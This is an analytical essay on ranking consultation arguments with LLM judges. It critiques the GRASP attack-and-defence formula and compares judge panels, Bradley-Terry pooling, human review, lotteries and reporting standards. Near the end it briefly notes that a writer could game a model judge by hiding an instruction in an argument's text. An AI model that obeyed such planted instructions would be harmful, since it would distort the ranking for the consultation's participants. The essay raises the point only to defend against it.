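1. **Score the attacks.** The model reads two arguments and returns an attack score, from 0 if the first does not undermine the second to 1 if it directly contradicts or strongly refutes it. The model scores each pair in both directions, so 40 arguments need 40 × 39 = 1,560 scores. The score for argument *i*'s attack on argument *j* is *Wᵢⱼ*.
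2. **Compute the defences.** An argument defends another by attacking its attackers. If *k* attacks *i* with a score of 0.8, and *i* attacks *j* with a score of 0.5, then *k* defends *j* by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding up all such routes gives *Dₖⱼ* = Σᵢ *WₖᵢWᵢⱼ*, or *D* = *W*² in matrix notation.
3. **Update the strengths.** Every argument starts with a strength *s* of 1. The formula below then gives each one a new strength.
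4. **Repeat** step 3 until the strengths stop changing, then sort the arguments by strength.

The update for argument *j* is

new *sⱼ* = (1 − γ)*sⱼ* + γ × (1 + β Σₖ *Dₖⱼsₖ*) / (1 + α Σᵢ *Wᵢⱼsᵢ*).

Attacks make the denominator larger, and defences make the numerator larger. Both count for more when they come from strong arguments. The parameter α sets the weight of attacks, β sets the weight of defences, and γ sets how far the strengths move in each round. The main experiments use α = 1, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.9. The model never scores support in these experiments, although GRASP's name includes the word "support".

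### An example with four arguments

Misra and colleagues illustrate the formula with a central claim, an objection to it, a reply to the objection and a quibble about the reply. The objection and the reply each have an attack score of 1, and the quibble has an attack score of 0.3. The example uses α = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 1.

In the first round, the objection attacks the claim at full strength and the reply defends it, so the claim's new strength is (1 + 0.5 × 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.75. Only the quibble attacks the reply, which has no defender, so the reply's strength is 1/(1 + 0.3) = 0.769, just above the claim's.

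| Round | Claim | Objection | Reply | Quibble | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | all tied |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.575 | 0.769 | 1 | quibble, reply, claim, objection |
| 2 | 0.879 | 0.650 | 0.769 | 1 | quibble, claim, reply, objection |
| 3 | 0.839 | 0.650 | 0.769 | 1 | quibble, claim, reply, objection |

By the second round, the reply has weakened the objection to 0.575, so the objection lowers the claim's strength less. The claim rises to (1 + 0.5 × 0.769)/(1 + 0.575) = 0.879 and is now stronger than the reply. It then drops slightly because the objection has partly recovered, and the strengths stop changing after the third round.

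The quibble ranks first throughout because nothing attacks it, even though it contributes least to the debate. An off-topic remark that nobody answered would tie with it for first.

### Structural sufficiency

Misra and colleagues designed GRASP to capture structural sufficiency, the standard they also gave the judges in one of their direct-ranking tests. An argument is structurally sufficient if, for every argument that attacks it, some argument in the debate attacks that attacker. An argument with no attackers qualifies automatically. Only objections that someone has made count, whereas under the older idea of global sufficiency, a good argument also deals with objections its author could have expected.

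Structural sufficiency is too easy to pass as a yes-or-no test in most debates. If every argument has at least one attacker, then every attacker has one too, and all the arguments are structurally sufficient. The ranking must therefore come from the strengths that the formula calculates, and the definition alone doesn't determine those strengths.

Misra and colleagues tested the formula on small artificial debates in which the definition implies that some arguments should outrank others. GRASP broke 0.3% of these conditions, compared with 22.8% for a simple formula called the H-categorizer. But the H-categorizer in this test only adds up the attacks on each argument. *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues, 2016) describes the original version, in which attacks from weak arguments count for less. GRASP without its defence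 term works in much the same way, which makes it a fairer baseline. It broke 7.1% of the conditions, so the full GRASP still does clearly better.

GRASP can also rank an attacked argument above one that nothing attacks. Suppose C attacks B and B attacks A, both with a score of 1. With GRASP's main settings, C has a strength of 1, B has 0.5, and A has (1 + 0.6)/(1 + 0.5) = 1.07, so A ranks first, ahead of the unattacked C. Bonzon and colleagues list the opposite rule, that unattacked arguments always come first, among the properties researchers have proposed for such formulas. They note that it needn't be mandatory, but Misra and colleagues adopt a similar condition for their own tests.

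### How much agreement improves

GRASP clearly makes the six judges' rankings of the StructDebate arguments more alike.

| Measure | Direct ranking, pools | GRASP, pools | Direct ranking, debates | GRASP, debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.337 | 0.623 | 0.309 | 0.626 |
| Normalised swap distance | 0.331 | 0.189 | 0.345 | 0.187 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.425 | 0.780 | 0.380 | 0.779 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.385 | 0.509 | 0.410 | 0.487 |
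| Top-5 overlap | 0.417 | 0.574 | 0.474 | 0.619 |

Two judges now put about 19% of pairs in opposite orders, down from a third. Tau rises 2.03-fold in the debates and 1.85-fold in the pools, so, measured by tau, Misra and colleagues' claim that GRASP more than doubles agreement in both settings is true only of the debates. Agreement also improves within each of the six themes, where swap distance falls from 0.30–0.35 to 0.16–0.19.

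The shortlists improve much less. On average, two judges' top threes share 1.2 arguments with direct ranking and 1.5 with GRASP. About half of a three-argument shortlist still depends on which model scored the attacks. Organisers who show only a few arguments would gain far less from GRASP than they might expect from the rise in tau.

### Least attacked first

An argument's total attack is the sum of the attack scores against it. In StructDebate, GRASP's rankings correlate with total attack at a rho of −0.955 in the pools and −0.960 in the debates, so GRASP comes close to listing the arguments from least to most attacked. Direct rankings have almost no correlation with total attack (−0.007 and 0.071).

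GRASP's defence term adds little to agreement between judges, as shown by a variant that first scales down all the attack scores. A defence is the product of two attack scores, so dividing every score by ten cuts attacks tenfold and defences a hundredfold, and defence then hardly affects the ranking. The variant ranks arguments almost purely by "least attacked first", with a rho of −1.000 in the pools and −0.998 in the debates. Its average tau between judges is still 0.604 in the pools and 0.607 in the debates, which preserves over 90% of GRASP's improvement on direct ranking. Its top-3 overlap, at 0.528 and 0.525, is higher than that of standard GRASP.

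An argument can escape attack because it is hard to answer or because it says little that an opponent needs to answer. For example, the argument that blockchain platforms could securely handle votes of unequal weight gives no reason why young people's votes should count for more, and opponents of giving them more weight could accept all of it. GPT-5.2 Chat found 17 attackers with an average score of only 0.17. All six judges' GRASP rankings put the argument in the top three of 40, while their direct rankings put it between 17th and 39th.

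The argument that voting systems can easily count a "None of the Above" option also reached the top three for every judge, and its ten attackers had an average score of 0.205. It is about whether the option is practical, not whether it is desirable. By contrast, Misra and colleagues list six arguments on central issues in a debate about breaking up technology monopolies, such as whether monopolies help or hinder innovation. The average attack scores against these arguments range from 0.57 to 0.70.

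Misra and colleagues take the highly ranked examples as evidence that GRASP promotes arguments that matter because of their position in the debate as a whole. But the attacks on these arguments are weak, which suggests that GRASP may instead rank side issues highly. Five selected examples aren't enough to decide between these explanations. A better test would have people rate how directly each argument bears on the motion, then check whether GRASP ranks the less relevant ones higher.

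Ranking by total attack would cause further problems in a real consultation:

- **Unequal sides.** StructDebate has equal numbers of arguments for and against each motion. Suppose a consultation receives 30 arguments against a proposal and 10 for it, and every argument attacks each opposing one with a score of 0.5. The total attack is then 15 on each argument in the minority and 5 on each argument in the majority, so "least attacked first" would put the whole minority at the bottom.
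- **Copied comments.** GRASP adds up attacks without checking whether they make the same point. An undefended argument that faces one unattacked opponent with a score of 0.5 has a strength of 1/1.5 = 0.67. If a campaign submits the same objection twenty times, its strength falls to 1/11 = 0.09.

Organisers could reduce the second problem by removing duplicates first. The first is harder to fix, because thirty people may have thirty different objections.

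### When attacks raise the score

The published formula can rank an argument last even though no other argument attacks it. In a debate with ten arguments on each side, where every argument attacks each opponent with a score of 0.5 and attacks no ally, all twenty strengths settle at about 2.6 under GRASP's main settings. An extra argument that none of them attacks keeps a strength of exactly 1 and comes last. That is a good result if the argument is an off-topic comment, but not if it went unattacked because nobody could answer it.

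Lighter attacks don't help in this debate either. If opponents attack one of the twenty arguments with scores of 0.4 instead of 0.5, its strength after the first round is 2.22, compared with 2.28 for its allies. Its defence comes from attacks on its attackers, so lighter attacks on it also reduce its defence. When there are many attacks on both sides, the lost defence can outweigh the benefit of being attacked less strongly.

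Misra and colleagues report the opposite pattern for StructDebate, even though many of its debates are dense with attacks. Perhaps real attack scores are uneven enough to reverse the effect, or the experiments used the scores on a different scale. Their project website shows the attack scores for all 300 debates, so other researchers could check.

### Do the judges agree about arguments or about sides?

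The average tau of 0.62 could also partly reflect agreement about which side is stronger. Suppose all six judges ranked every argument from the same side above every argument from the other, but ordered the arguments within each side at random. In a pool, any two judges would agree on the 400 pairs with one argument from each side and, on average, on half of the other 380, so tau would average 400/780 = 0.51. In a debate, it would average 100/190 = 0.53.

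This can't be the whole explanation, because the top-3 overlap would then be only 0.15 in the pools and 0.30 in the debates, well below the actual figures. But a milder shared preference is possible. The instructions for generating the debates required only the side opposing the motion to address the previous turn, which may have made its attacks more direct. Misra and colleagues break down agreement by theme but not by side. Computing tau separately for each side's arguments would show how much of the improvement remains.

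### Are the attack scores accurate?

GRASP needs accurate attack scores as well as consistent ones. The correlations between different judges' attack scores mostly lie between 0.55 and 0.95, but judges could reach the lower end of this range by agreeing only about who is on which side. If each model gave opponents an average score of 0.6 and allies an average of 0.1, with independent random variation around these averages (standard deviation 0.2), the correlation would be about 0.6.

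Misra and colleagues also tested the scores on arguments written by people. They used 12 pages from the debating website iDebate, which contain 152 pairs of points and counterpoints matched by the site's editors. Six models, five of them StructDebate judges, scored how strongly the arguments on each page attacked one another. Counterpoints attacked the points they were written to answer with an average score of 0.756, compared with 0.382 for all other arguments on the page.

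A counterpoint scored higher than another randomly chosen argument with probability 0.829 (the AUC). Random scoring would give 0.5. However, half the arguments on a page are on the same side as the point and so are unlikely to attack it. A model that could only tell the two sides apart, and gave every opposing argument the same score, would therefore reach 0.75. The arguments the model scored as the strongest attackers are better evidence that it can recognise a specific rebuttal.

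| Position of the counterpoint among a point's attackers | Models' scores | Knowing only the sides |
|---|---|---|
| First | 23% | 8% |
| Top three | 49% | 24% |
| Top five | 67% | 39% |

The models identify rebuttals much better than guessing based on sides would, but in about three cases out of four they score some other argument higher than the rebuttal. Not all of these are mistakes, because an argument elsewhere on the page may also answer the point well.

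People don't always agree about attacks either. For *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), three people with expertise in EU politics labelled whether arguments from European Parliament debates attacked each other, supported each other or did neither, and Cohen's kappa between them ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. Two careful people could therefore produce quite different attack tables for the same debate, and GRASP would rank the arguments differently for each table.

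Models also find attacks where there probably are none. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) reports that models asked directly for the relation between two arguments tend to rely on surface wording. About 18% of the attacks they found were between two arguments by the same person. A method that also used the probabilities the model assigned to each answer cut this to 7%. GRASP asks the model directly, and in its ranking a false attack between two arguments on the same side both weakens the attacked argument and defends the opposing arguments it attacks.

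### Predicting votes

Misra and colleagues tested whether GRASP measures persuasiveness by using it to predict the winners of online debates. They started with 78,376 debates and kept the 6,967 that had enough rounds, enough votes and a clear winner. For each debate, they added up the GRASP strengths of each side's arguments and predicted that the side with the higher total would win. On the 5,717 debates set aside for testing, the prediction matched the voters' choice of the more convincing side 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. Always picking the side against the motion would have been right about 59% of the time.

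Misra and colleagues interpret this as support for their view that structural strength and persuasiveness are different. They may be right, but a score that measured nothing would predict votes just as badly. The test also took its attack scores from RoBERTa-large-MNLI, not from the LLM judges. That model is much smaller and older than the judges, and estimates whether one text contradicts another. The result therefore leaves open whether GRASP would predict votes with attack scores from LLM judges.

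Showing that GRASP measures structural strength would require people to judge how well each argument stood up to the attacks in a debate. If their rankings matched GRASP's more closely than they matched direct rankings or total attack, that would be good evidence for GRASP. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that human validation of structural sufficiency is limited.

### The missing comparison

For a pool of 40 arguments, GRASP combines 1,560 scores from each model, while direct ranking relies on a single answer. Each argument is involved in 78 of those scores, so random errors largely cancel out. Some of the rise in agreement could come from this averaging rather than from attacks or defences.

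A fair comparison would give another method the same number of calls. For example, asking an LLM judge which argument is better in each of the 780 pairs, in both orders, also takes 1,560 calls. The Bradley–Terry method could then turn the verdicts into a ranking. Misra and colleagues tested neither this method nor the average of several direct rankings.

Some evidence suggests that pairwise comparison would do well. The two best models that Ocampo and colleagues tested agreed about as closely as GRASP's judges do on average, with a tau of 0.60 to 0.63 and a rho of 0.79 to 0.82, depending on the prompt. But most of their other models agreed far less, and GRASP's figures are averages over all six of its judges, so the comparison is biased in favor of the pairwise method.

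Brocai and Becker (2026) explain in *Pair Difficulty Matters* why pooled comparisons can give a good ranking even when single verdicts look unreliable. Judges contradict themselves mostly on pairs of similar quality, and mistakes on those pairs hardly affect the overall order. They support this with a simulation and two collections of human-rated texts. Their results concern the accuracy of a single judge's ranking, so they don't show that different judges would agree.

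The extra calls also limit where GRASP is practical. A consultation with 300 opinions would need 89,700 attack scores. Misra and colleagues suggest filtering out unlikely attacks before scoring. This would help, but the filter would need to be reliable, because wrongly discarding an attack would raise the rank of the argument it targets.

### Do the scores always settle?

Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths settle on a single result if the weights for attack and defence are small enough. For attack, the condition is

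α ≤ 1 / (4 × the largest total attack on any argument).

The main setting of α = 1 is far above this bound. In the technology debate, GPT-5.2 Chat gave one argument 12 attackers with an average score of 0.64, for a total attack of 7.68. The theorem therefore requires an α of at most 0.033, about a thirtieth of the value used. Misra and colleagues point out that the bound covers the worst case and that the strengths can settle even when α exceeds it, as they do in the four-argument example. They also report that GRASP settled in every artificial debate.

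The strengths don't always settle. Suppose each side has ten arguments that attack only their opponents, with scores of 0.6 for one side's attacks and 0.4 for the other's. With the main settings, the side with the stronger attacks reaches a strength of about 84 after five rounds, while the other falls to about 0.09. The gap keeps growing without limit because each side's arguments defend one another, so the stronger side gains strength every round while its attackers weaken. Attacks between arguments on the same side can prevent this, and StructDebate's scores appear to have settled, judging by the number of rounds that Misra and colleagues plot.

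Older formulas don't have this problem. *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* (2024) describes three standard formulas that use only attacks and are known to converge to a unique result. GRASP loses this guarantee by including a defence term, which adds about 0.02 to tau in StructDebate. Lowering α and β to meet the theorem's conditions would restore the guarantee, but it would also move the ranking even closer to "least attacked first".

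### GRASP as an audit layer

Misra and colleagues propose GRASP as an audit layer alongside another ranking. A consultation could choose its arguments by quality, then use GRASP to flag those that rank much lower for structural strength. The researchers describe these as arguments "whose appeal outpaces their dialectical support". They warn against using GRASP to make decisions on its own, and they don't present it as a measure of truth or persuasiveness.

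An advantage of GRASP is that people can inspect its scores. Someone whose argument came 20th can see which arguments the model counted as attacks and how strongly it scored each one, whereas a direct ranking would show only the argument's position. If a score is clearly wrong, an official can correct it and run the formula again. But the model gives no reasons for its scores, and few people will check 1,560 of them.

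Since GRASP's rankings mostly follow total attack, a flag would usually mean that an argument had drawn many objections. Weak arguments draw many objections, but so do strong ones on the points people care about most, so removing flagged arguments could take the central dispute out of the shortlist. An organiser could make better use of the attack scores by showing each selected argument next to its strongest rebuttal, so that readers could judge how well the argument stands up. On the iDebate pages, the editors' counterpoint was among the three highest-scoring attackers about half the time, so a person could pick the best reply from a short list.

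## Pooling judges and showing their disagreement

An organiser can make a ranking depend less on one model by having several models each rank the whole list directly, then sorting the arguments by their average rank. This gives the same order as Borda aggregation and doesn't require scoring any attacks. If six judges put an argument 2nd, 4th, 5th, 9th, 12th and 16th, its average rank is 8.

### How much averaging helps

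The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts how reproducible such an average is. If the rankings of any two judges have an average correlation of *r*, the average of *m* judges has a reproducibility of

R = *m*·*r* / (1 + (*m* − 1)·*r*).

R is the expected correlation between this panel's average ranks and those of a second panel of *m* comparable judges. It rises with *m* because averaging partly cancels the judges' individual peculiarities. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking language models, applies the formula to panels of LLM judges in the same way.

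The formula can be applied to Misra and colleagues' results, using the average Spearman's rho between two judges as *r*, although they did not test averaged rankings. In the table, the figures for three or more judges are calculated, and the others are measured.

| Ranking method | Pools of 40 | Debates of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, direct ranking | 0.425 | 0.380 |
| Average of 3 judges | 0.69 | 0.65 |
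| Average of 6 judges | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Average of 12 judges | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| One judge, GRASP | 0.780 | 0.779 |

Replacing all six judges with six others should therefore change the order about as much as replacing the one model behind a GRASP ranking. The panel needs six calls, while GRASP needs 1,560 for a pool and 380 for a debate. For a pool, the panel processes about 10,000 tokens of argument text, compared with roughly 130,000 for GRASP. Averaging six GRASP judges would also improve GRASP, to about 0.96, but would take 9,360 calls per pool.

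The calculation assumes that the organiser averages the ranks, that the judges are comparable, and that their differences from one another are independent. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) used the formula for a panel of five judges from different companies and treated the result as an upper bound because such judges are only roughly interchangeable. Using the average correlation over many debates also makes the result slightly too high. If *r* were 0.2 in half of the debates and 0.65 in the other half, the mean would still be 0.425, but the average R for six judges would be 0.76 instead of 0.82.

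The StructDebate rankings would allow a direct check of the formula without new calls to the judges. Six judges can be split into two panels of three in ten ways. If the formula holds, the two panels' average ranks should correlate at about 0.69 in the pools and 0.65 in the debates.

The formula also gives the number of judges needed to reach a chosen R. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark for drawings by language models, uses it this way to decide how many people should rate each drawing. An R of 0.75 requires 3(1 − *r*)/*r* judges, rounded up, which is five for either kind of StructDebate list. An R of 0.9 would require 13 judges for the pools and 15 for the debates. Panels of human raters may need to be about as large. In an earlier collection of drawings that *PainterBench* used as a guide, two people's creativity ratings correlated at only 0.39, but the average of eight ratings had a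 reliability of 0.84.

A high R doesn't guarantee a stable shortlist. If the judges' scores follow a bell curve, two panels of six judges would share about 1.7 of their top three arguments in a pool. Two single judges shared 1.2, and two GRASP judges shared 1.5. Even with panels of six, more than a third of the shortlist would depend on which judges were on the panel.

### Shared errors and buried arguments

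Averaging removes only what the judges do not share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how much nine models share by having them decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

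effective votes = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)·φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

This is the Spearman–Brown formula without the *r* in the numerator. Putting the error correlation into the full formula gives an R of 0.85, so a second panel of nine comparable models would make largely the same mistakes as the first. A panel's reproducibility is therefore no evidence that it is right. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items.

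Larger panels hardly help. Five of the nine judges already supplied 90% of the effective votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same kinds of question and found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. Their panel reproduced the spread of human opinion on each item about as well as two to four randomly chosen people did, and they estimate that adding more models of the same kind would bring little improvement.

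Choosing models from different companies isn't enough to fix this. In the nine-judge study, errors were only slightly more correlated within a company than between companies, and the judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies. Li and colleagues had more success by choosing models according to their errors. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and swapped out at most two. These swaps raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed ranked between 1st and 6th for accuracy, and those they added ranked between 15th and 32nd. An organiser would need items with trusted human labels to make such swaps.

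Averaging also changes which arguments can make the shortlist. The argument for search warrants that one judge ranked 5th and another ranked last has an average rank of 13.6 out of 20, and the one about a "None of the Above" option averages 13.5. Neither would come near a shortlist of five, although each is on one judge's shortlist. That may be the right result if the judge who liked the argument made a mistake. But if that judge was the only one to value a certain kind of argument, the panel will leave out that kind every time.

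When judges follow different standards, averaging their rankings produces a compromise that nobody chose. The three imaginary judges who weighted logic, rhetoric and dialectic differently each ranked a different argument first. Averaging their ranks would put the reply to the objection first, because all three judges ranked it first or second, and the account of police stops last, because two of them ranked it last. An organiser who wants to hear personal experience should not rely on the average to rank the arguments.

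### Panels, single judges and discussion

A panel can be less accurate than its best member. In the nine-judge study, the best single judge was 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote on three test sets and about as accurate on the fourth. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped. But an organiser can identify the best judge only by comparing the judges' answers with correct ones, which seldom exist for rankings of arguments.

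*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) found that the best judge also changes with the task. Among the small models it used from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Google's was the most accurate at estimating the number of discs in a jar and at forecasting football results, but Anthropic's was best at predicting which research papers a conference had accepted. A mixed panel may therefore do worse than the best model, but it protects an organiser who would otherwise have picked the worst.

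Panels can also be more self-consistent than their members. Feng and colleagues combined three models' verdicts on pairs of answers. The combined verdicts had fewer contradictions than the best member's, by 2% to 7% for a panel of strong models and 2% to 15% for a panel of weaker ones. These figures don't measure accuracy.

Another option is to let the judges discuss their verdicts, but the evidence on whether this helps looks contradictory at first. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had groups of three different models talk until they agreed, and the agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the models' separate answers in all four tasks. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that forcing a consensus reduced accuracy. Their judges read debates about scientific and technological developments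 and decided which of two claims was true. Panels of three were right 54% of the time when they voted and 44% when they had to talk until they agreed.

The difference is probably due to which models were on the panels. Carro and colleagues tested forced consensus only on copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and discussion among copies did not help in the other study either. When Carro and colleagues let seven judges drawn from several models discuss a debate without having to agree, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. With seven copies of Claude, it fell slightly, from 51% to 48%, which could be due to chance. Expanding panels from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy under any of the methods.

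The panels of copies also show how discussion can go wrong. Judges in the minority were far more likely to change their answer than judges in the majority, and those with a correct answer gave it up at a higher rate than those with a wrong one. The setup was artificial because the researchers had instructed some judges to start from false beliefs, which is also why accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

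Neither study had models rank arguments. Another drawback of discussion for a consultation is that it ends with a single answer, which can hide the earlier disagreement. An organiser who wants to try discussion should first have each model rank the list alone, and keep those rankings.

### Pooling comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model

The organiser can also pool the judges' verdicts on pairs by putting them all into one table. The Bradley–Terry model then turns them into a strength γ for each argument, as it does with one judge's verdicts, and argument *i* beats argument *j* with probability γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

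Suppose six judges prefer A to B by four votes to two, and B to C by four votes to two, but have not compared A with C. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these votes exactly, because 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) are both two thirds. They also predict that A would beat C with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If the judges then compare A with C and prefer A by five votes to one, the strengths change only slightly, to about 4.5, 2.1 and 1.

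Because the model can fill in missing pairs, the organiser can divide the pairs among the judges. With 40 arguments and six judges, each judge could compare 130 of the 780 pairs. But the organiser would have only one judge's verdict on each pair and could not see where the judges disagree. Having all six compare every pair takes 4,680 calls, or 9,360 if each pair is presented in both orders.

The strengths can also hide disagreement. Suppose that in the example C beats A by four votes to two. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each argument has six wins and six losses, so the model gives all three the same strength, as it would if the judges had split three to three on every pair. An organiser should therefore publish the votes on close pairs along with the strengths.

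The basic model trusts every judge equally. *Who can we trust?* (2026) and *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) extend it to allow for differences in reliability. In a typical version, judge *k* prefers *i* to *j* with probability

γᵢᵃ / (γᵢᵃ + γⱼᵃ),

where the exponent *a* is estimated separately for each judge. An *a* near 0 describes a judge that picks at random, and a large *a* one that nearly always picks the stronger argument. The version in *Who can we trust?* did better than simple averaging on several benchmarks of machine-written text, and its estimates of reliability matched independent measures of the judges' performance.

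This would be a good way to reduce the influence of a model that always answers "B". It is riskier with arguments, because the estimates come from the verdicts alone, with no correct answers to check them against. A judge with an unusual but defensible standard, like the strict examiner in the Thai bar study, could get a low weight just for being in the minority.

### Sending disputed arguments to people

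An organiser can use the disagreement to decide what people should read, instead of averaging it out. Arguments that every judge shortlists go through, arguments that no judge shortlists stay out, and a person decides about the rest. If each judge shortlists five of the 20 arguments in a StructDebate debate, the person would have about nine or more to decide on, which takes only a few minutes to read.

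Reviewing disputes takes much more work when there are thousands of comments, and the amount depends on what counts as a dispute. Najera and colleagues propose this kind of review for public comments. In their test with 17 categories, the four models disagreed on the label for 883 of the 1,260 comments. At two minutes each, reading them would take 29 hours. Only 266 comments got three or more themes or divided the models on whether the writer supported the proposal. Reading those would take about nine hours.

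There is little evidence that such review improves the result. Najera and colleagues tried it with only one annotator, and they point out that the annotator's revisions don't measure quality. When Feng and colleagues showed two people the same pair of similar answers in opposite orders, the two people's verdicts conflicted 33% of the time. This suggests that one reader is not enough to settle a close case.

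If several people review an argument, they should probably vote before they discuss it. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people in discussion groups were right 63% of the time after reading a debate and 62% of the time after also discussing it with each other.

Reviewing only the disputed arguments also misses those that the models agree on but people would disagree about. In the Thai bar study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, checking where the three leading models disagreed would have done little to identify the three answers that divided the examiners. People should therefore also read a random sample of the arguments that the judges agreed on, including some that no judge shortlisted.

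A writer could game this system by getting one model to rank a poor argument highly, for instance by hiding an instruction in the text. The writer would gain little, since a person would then read the argument. The reviewers have more power to distort the result, so the organiser should record their decisions and show them the arguments without names or model rankings.

### Publishing each judge's rank

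A website could show next to each argument that six models placed it between 5th and 20th. This takes almost no extra work once the models have ranked the list. *LLM-FACETS* does something similar for other texts, showing each judge's score and reasoning along with the spread between judges. Najera and colleagues recommend keeping every label and the name of the model that gave it, so that people can challenge the result.

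Publishing each judge's ranks protects against an organiser who runs several models and keeps only the ranking they prefer, but only if the organiser names the judges before running them. Writers could study the published ranks to learn which arguments each model ranks highly, so the organiser should keep the ranks private until submissions close. Writers could still use them in the next consultation if it has the same judges.

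It is harder to know what readers would do with the numbers. Some might ignore them, and others might take a wide range as a sign that an argument is bad. The studies of panels discussed here did not test this. An organiser could show the ranks to a random half of visitors and see whether they open more of the low-ranked arguments than the other half do.

### Reserved places

A shortlist can reserve places for arguments that at least one judge rates highly. For example, three of five places could go to the arguments with the best average rank, and the other two to those ranked highest by any single judge. This would help an argument that one judge puts first and the rest put in the middle, but not the argument about warrants, whose best rank was 5th.

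Some reserved places will go to arguments that a judge ranked highly by mistake. If the judges differ only through random noise, an argument that any one judge ranks highest probably got there by luck. An organiser should therefore run each judge again with the arguments in a different order, and reserve a place only if the argument keeps its high rank. A judge that ranks at random would also fill its reserved places at random, so it makes sense to exclude judges that fail a simple test, such as ranking an argument above a copy with its main reason removed.

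Reserved places are probably the easiest of these remedies to game. To reach the shortlist through an average, a writer needs high scores from most of the panel, but a reserved place requires a high score from only one judge, which can be the weakest model. An organiser could also add a judge known to favour one side. Requiring high scores from two judges from different companies would make both kinds of manipulation harder, but it would again exclude arguments that only one judge rates highly.

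None of the panel experiments above tested reserved places, so the case for them rests on the value of hearing unusual arguments. That case is strongest when the places go to points missing from the rest of the shortlist, and a person would have to check that they are missing.

### Drawing lots

If nobody can justify ranking one argument above another, a lottery at least gives both a known chance of being selected. For example, two of twenty arguments might be in every judge's top five, and nine others in only some judges' top fives. The two get the first two of five places, and a lottery among the nine fills the other three, so each of the nine has a one-in-three chance.

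The draw can also give more weight to arguments that more judges shortlisted. The simplest way is to pick one of the six judges at random and use its shortlist. An argument on three of the six lists then has a 50% chance of appearing, and one on a single list has a 17% chance. If the organiser draws the judge before running any of them, this takes one call. The shortlist is no better than that judge's ranking, but drawing a new judge each time avoids repeatedly excluding the same writers through the use of a single model.

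A website can draw arguments at random for each visitor. If it draws three of nine, each argument would reach about a third of visitors. But visitors would then read different arguments, which makes a common discussion harder. A printed ballot guide would need a single draw for all readers.

Writers could improve their chances by submitting the same point many times in different words, so the organiser has to merge duplicates before the draw. An organiser could also repeat the draw until an argument they favour wins. Announcing the method beforehand and using a public source of random numbers, such as a state lottery result, would prevent that.

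The panel experiments did not test lotteries either, but a lottery's effects are easy to study. Because chance decides who sees which argument, the organiser can compare the later votes or comments of visitors who saw an argument with those of equally eligible visitors who did not. If seeing the disputed arguments does not change how people vote or comment, an elaborate procedure for choosing among them is not worth the effort.

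### A minimum report

Whichever method an organiser chooses, anyone who ranks arguments with a model should publish at least the following:

- **The judges used.** Give the exact model versions, the prompt, the settings and the order in which the models received the arguments. State whether the organiser chose the judges before seeing any rankings.
- **Re-runs.** Have each judge rank the same list again, and report how much of its shortlist stays the same.
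- **Top-k overlap at the real cut-off.** If the page shows five arguments, report the average overlap between the judges' top fives, along with the overlap expected by chance. Also give the number of arguments that only some of the judges shortlisted.
- **The farthest judge.** Name it, give its distance from the consensus of the other judges, and identify the argument whose rank it changed the most.

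The report should also describe the list of arguments, because agreement figures depend on how much the arguments vary. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against lists of ten points. A common reliability statistic was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, so the statistic gave almost no information about the judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, the same statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

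Zhu therefore recommends publishing how much the judged material varies alongside any reliability figure, and reporting errors by type when correct answers exist. Haiku, for example, accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. An organiser who tests judges on damaged copies of arguments could likewise report how often each judge preferred the damaged copy to the original.

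With six judges and one re-run each, the report takes twelve calls for a list of forty arguments. A notice on the consultation page could be as short as this invented one:

> Six AI models ranked 40 arguments, and this page shows the five with the best average rank. We chose the models before the consultation opened. On average, any two models' top fives shared 2.1 arguments, compared with 0.6 by chance. One argument was in every model's top five, and 14 others were in some models' top fives but not all. When a model ranked the list again, an average of four of its top five stayed the same. Model F differed most from the others, reversing 31% of pairs, and moved argument 17 from 6th place to 34th. You can read all 40 arguments and every model's ranking here.
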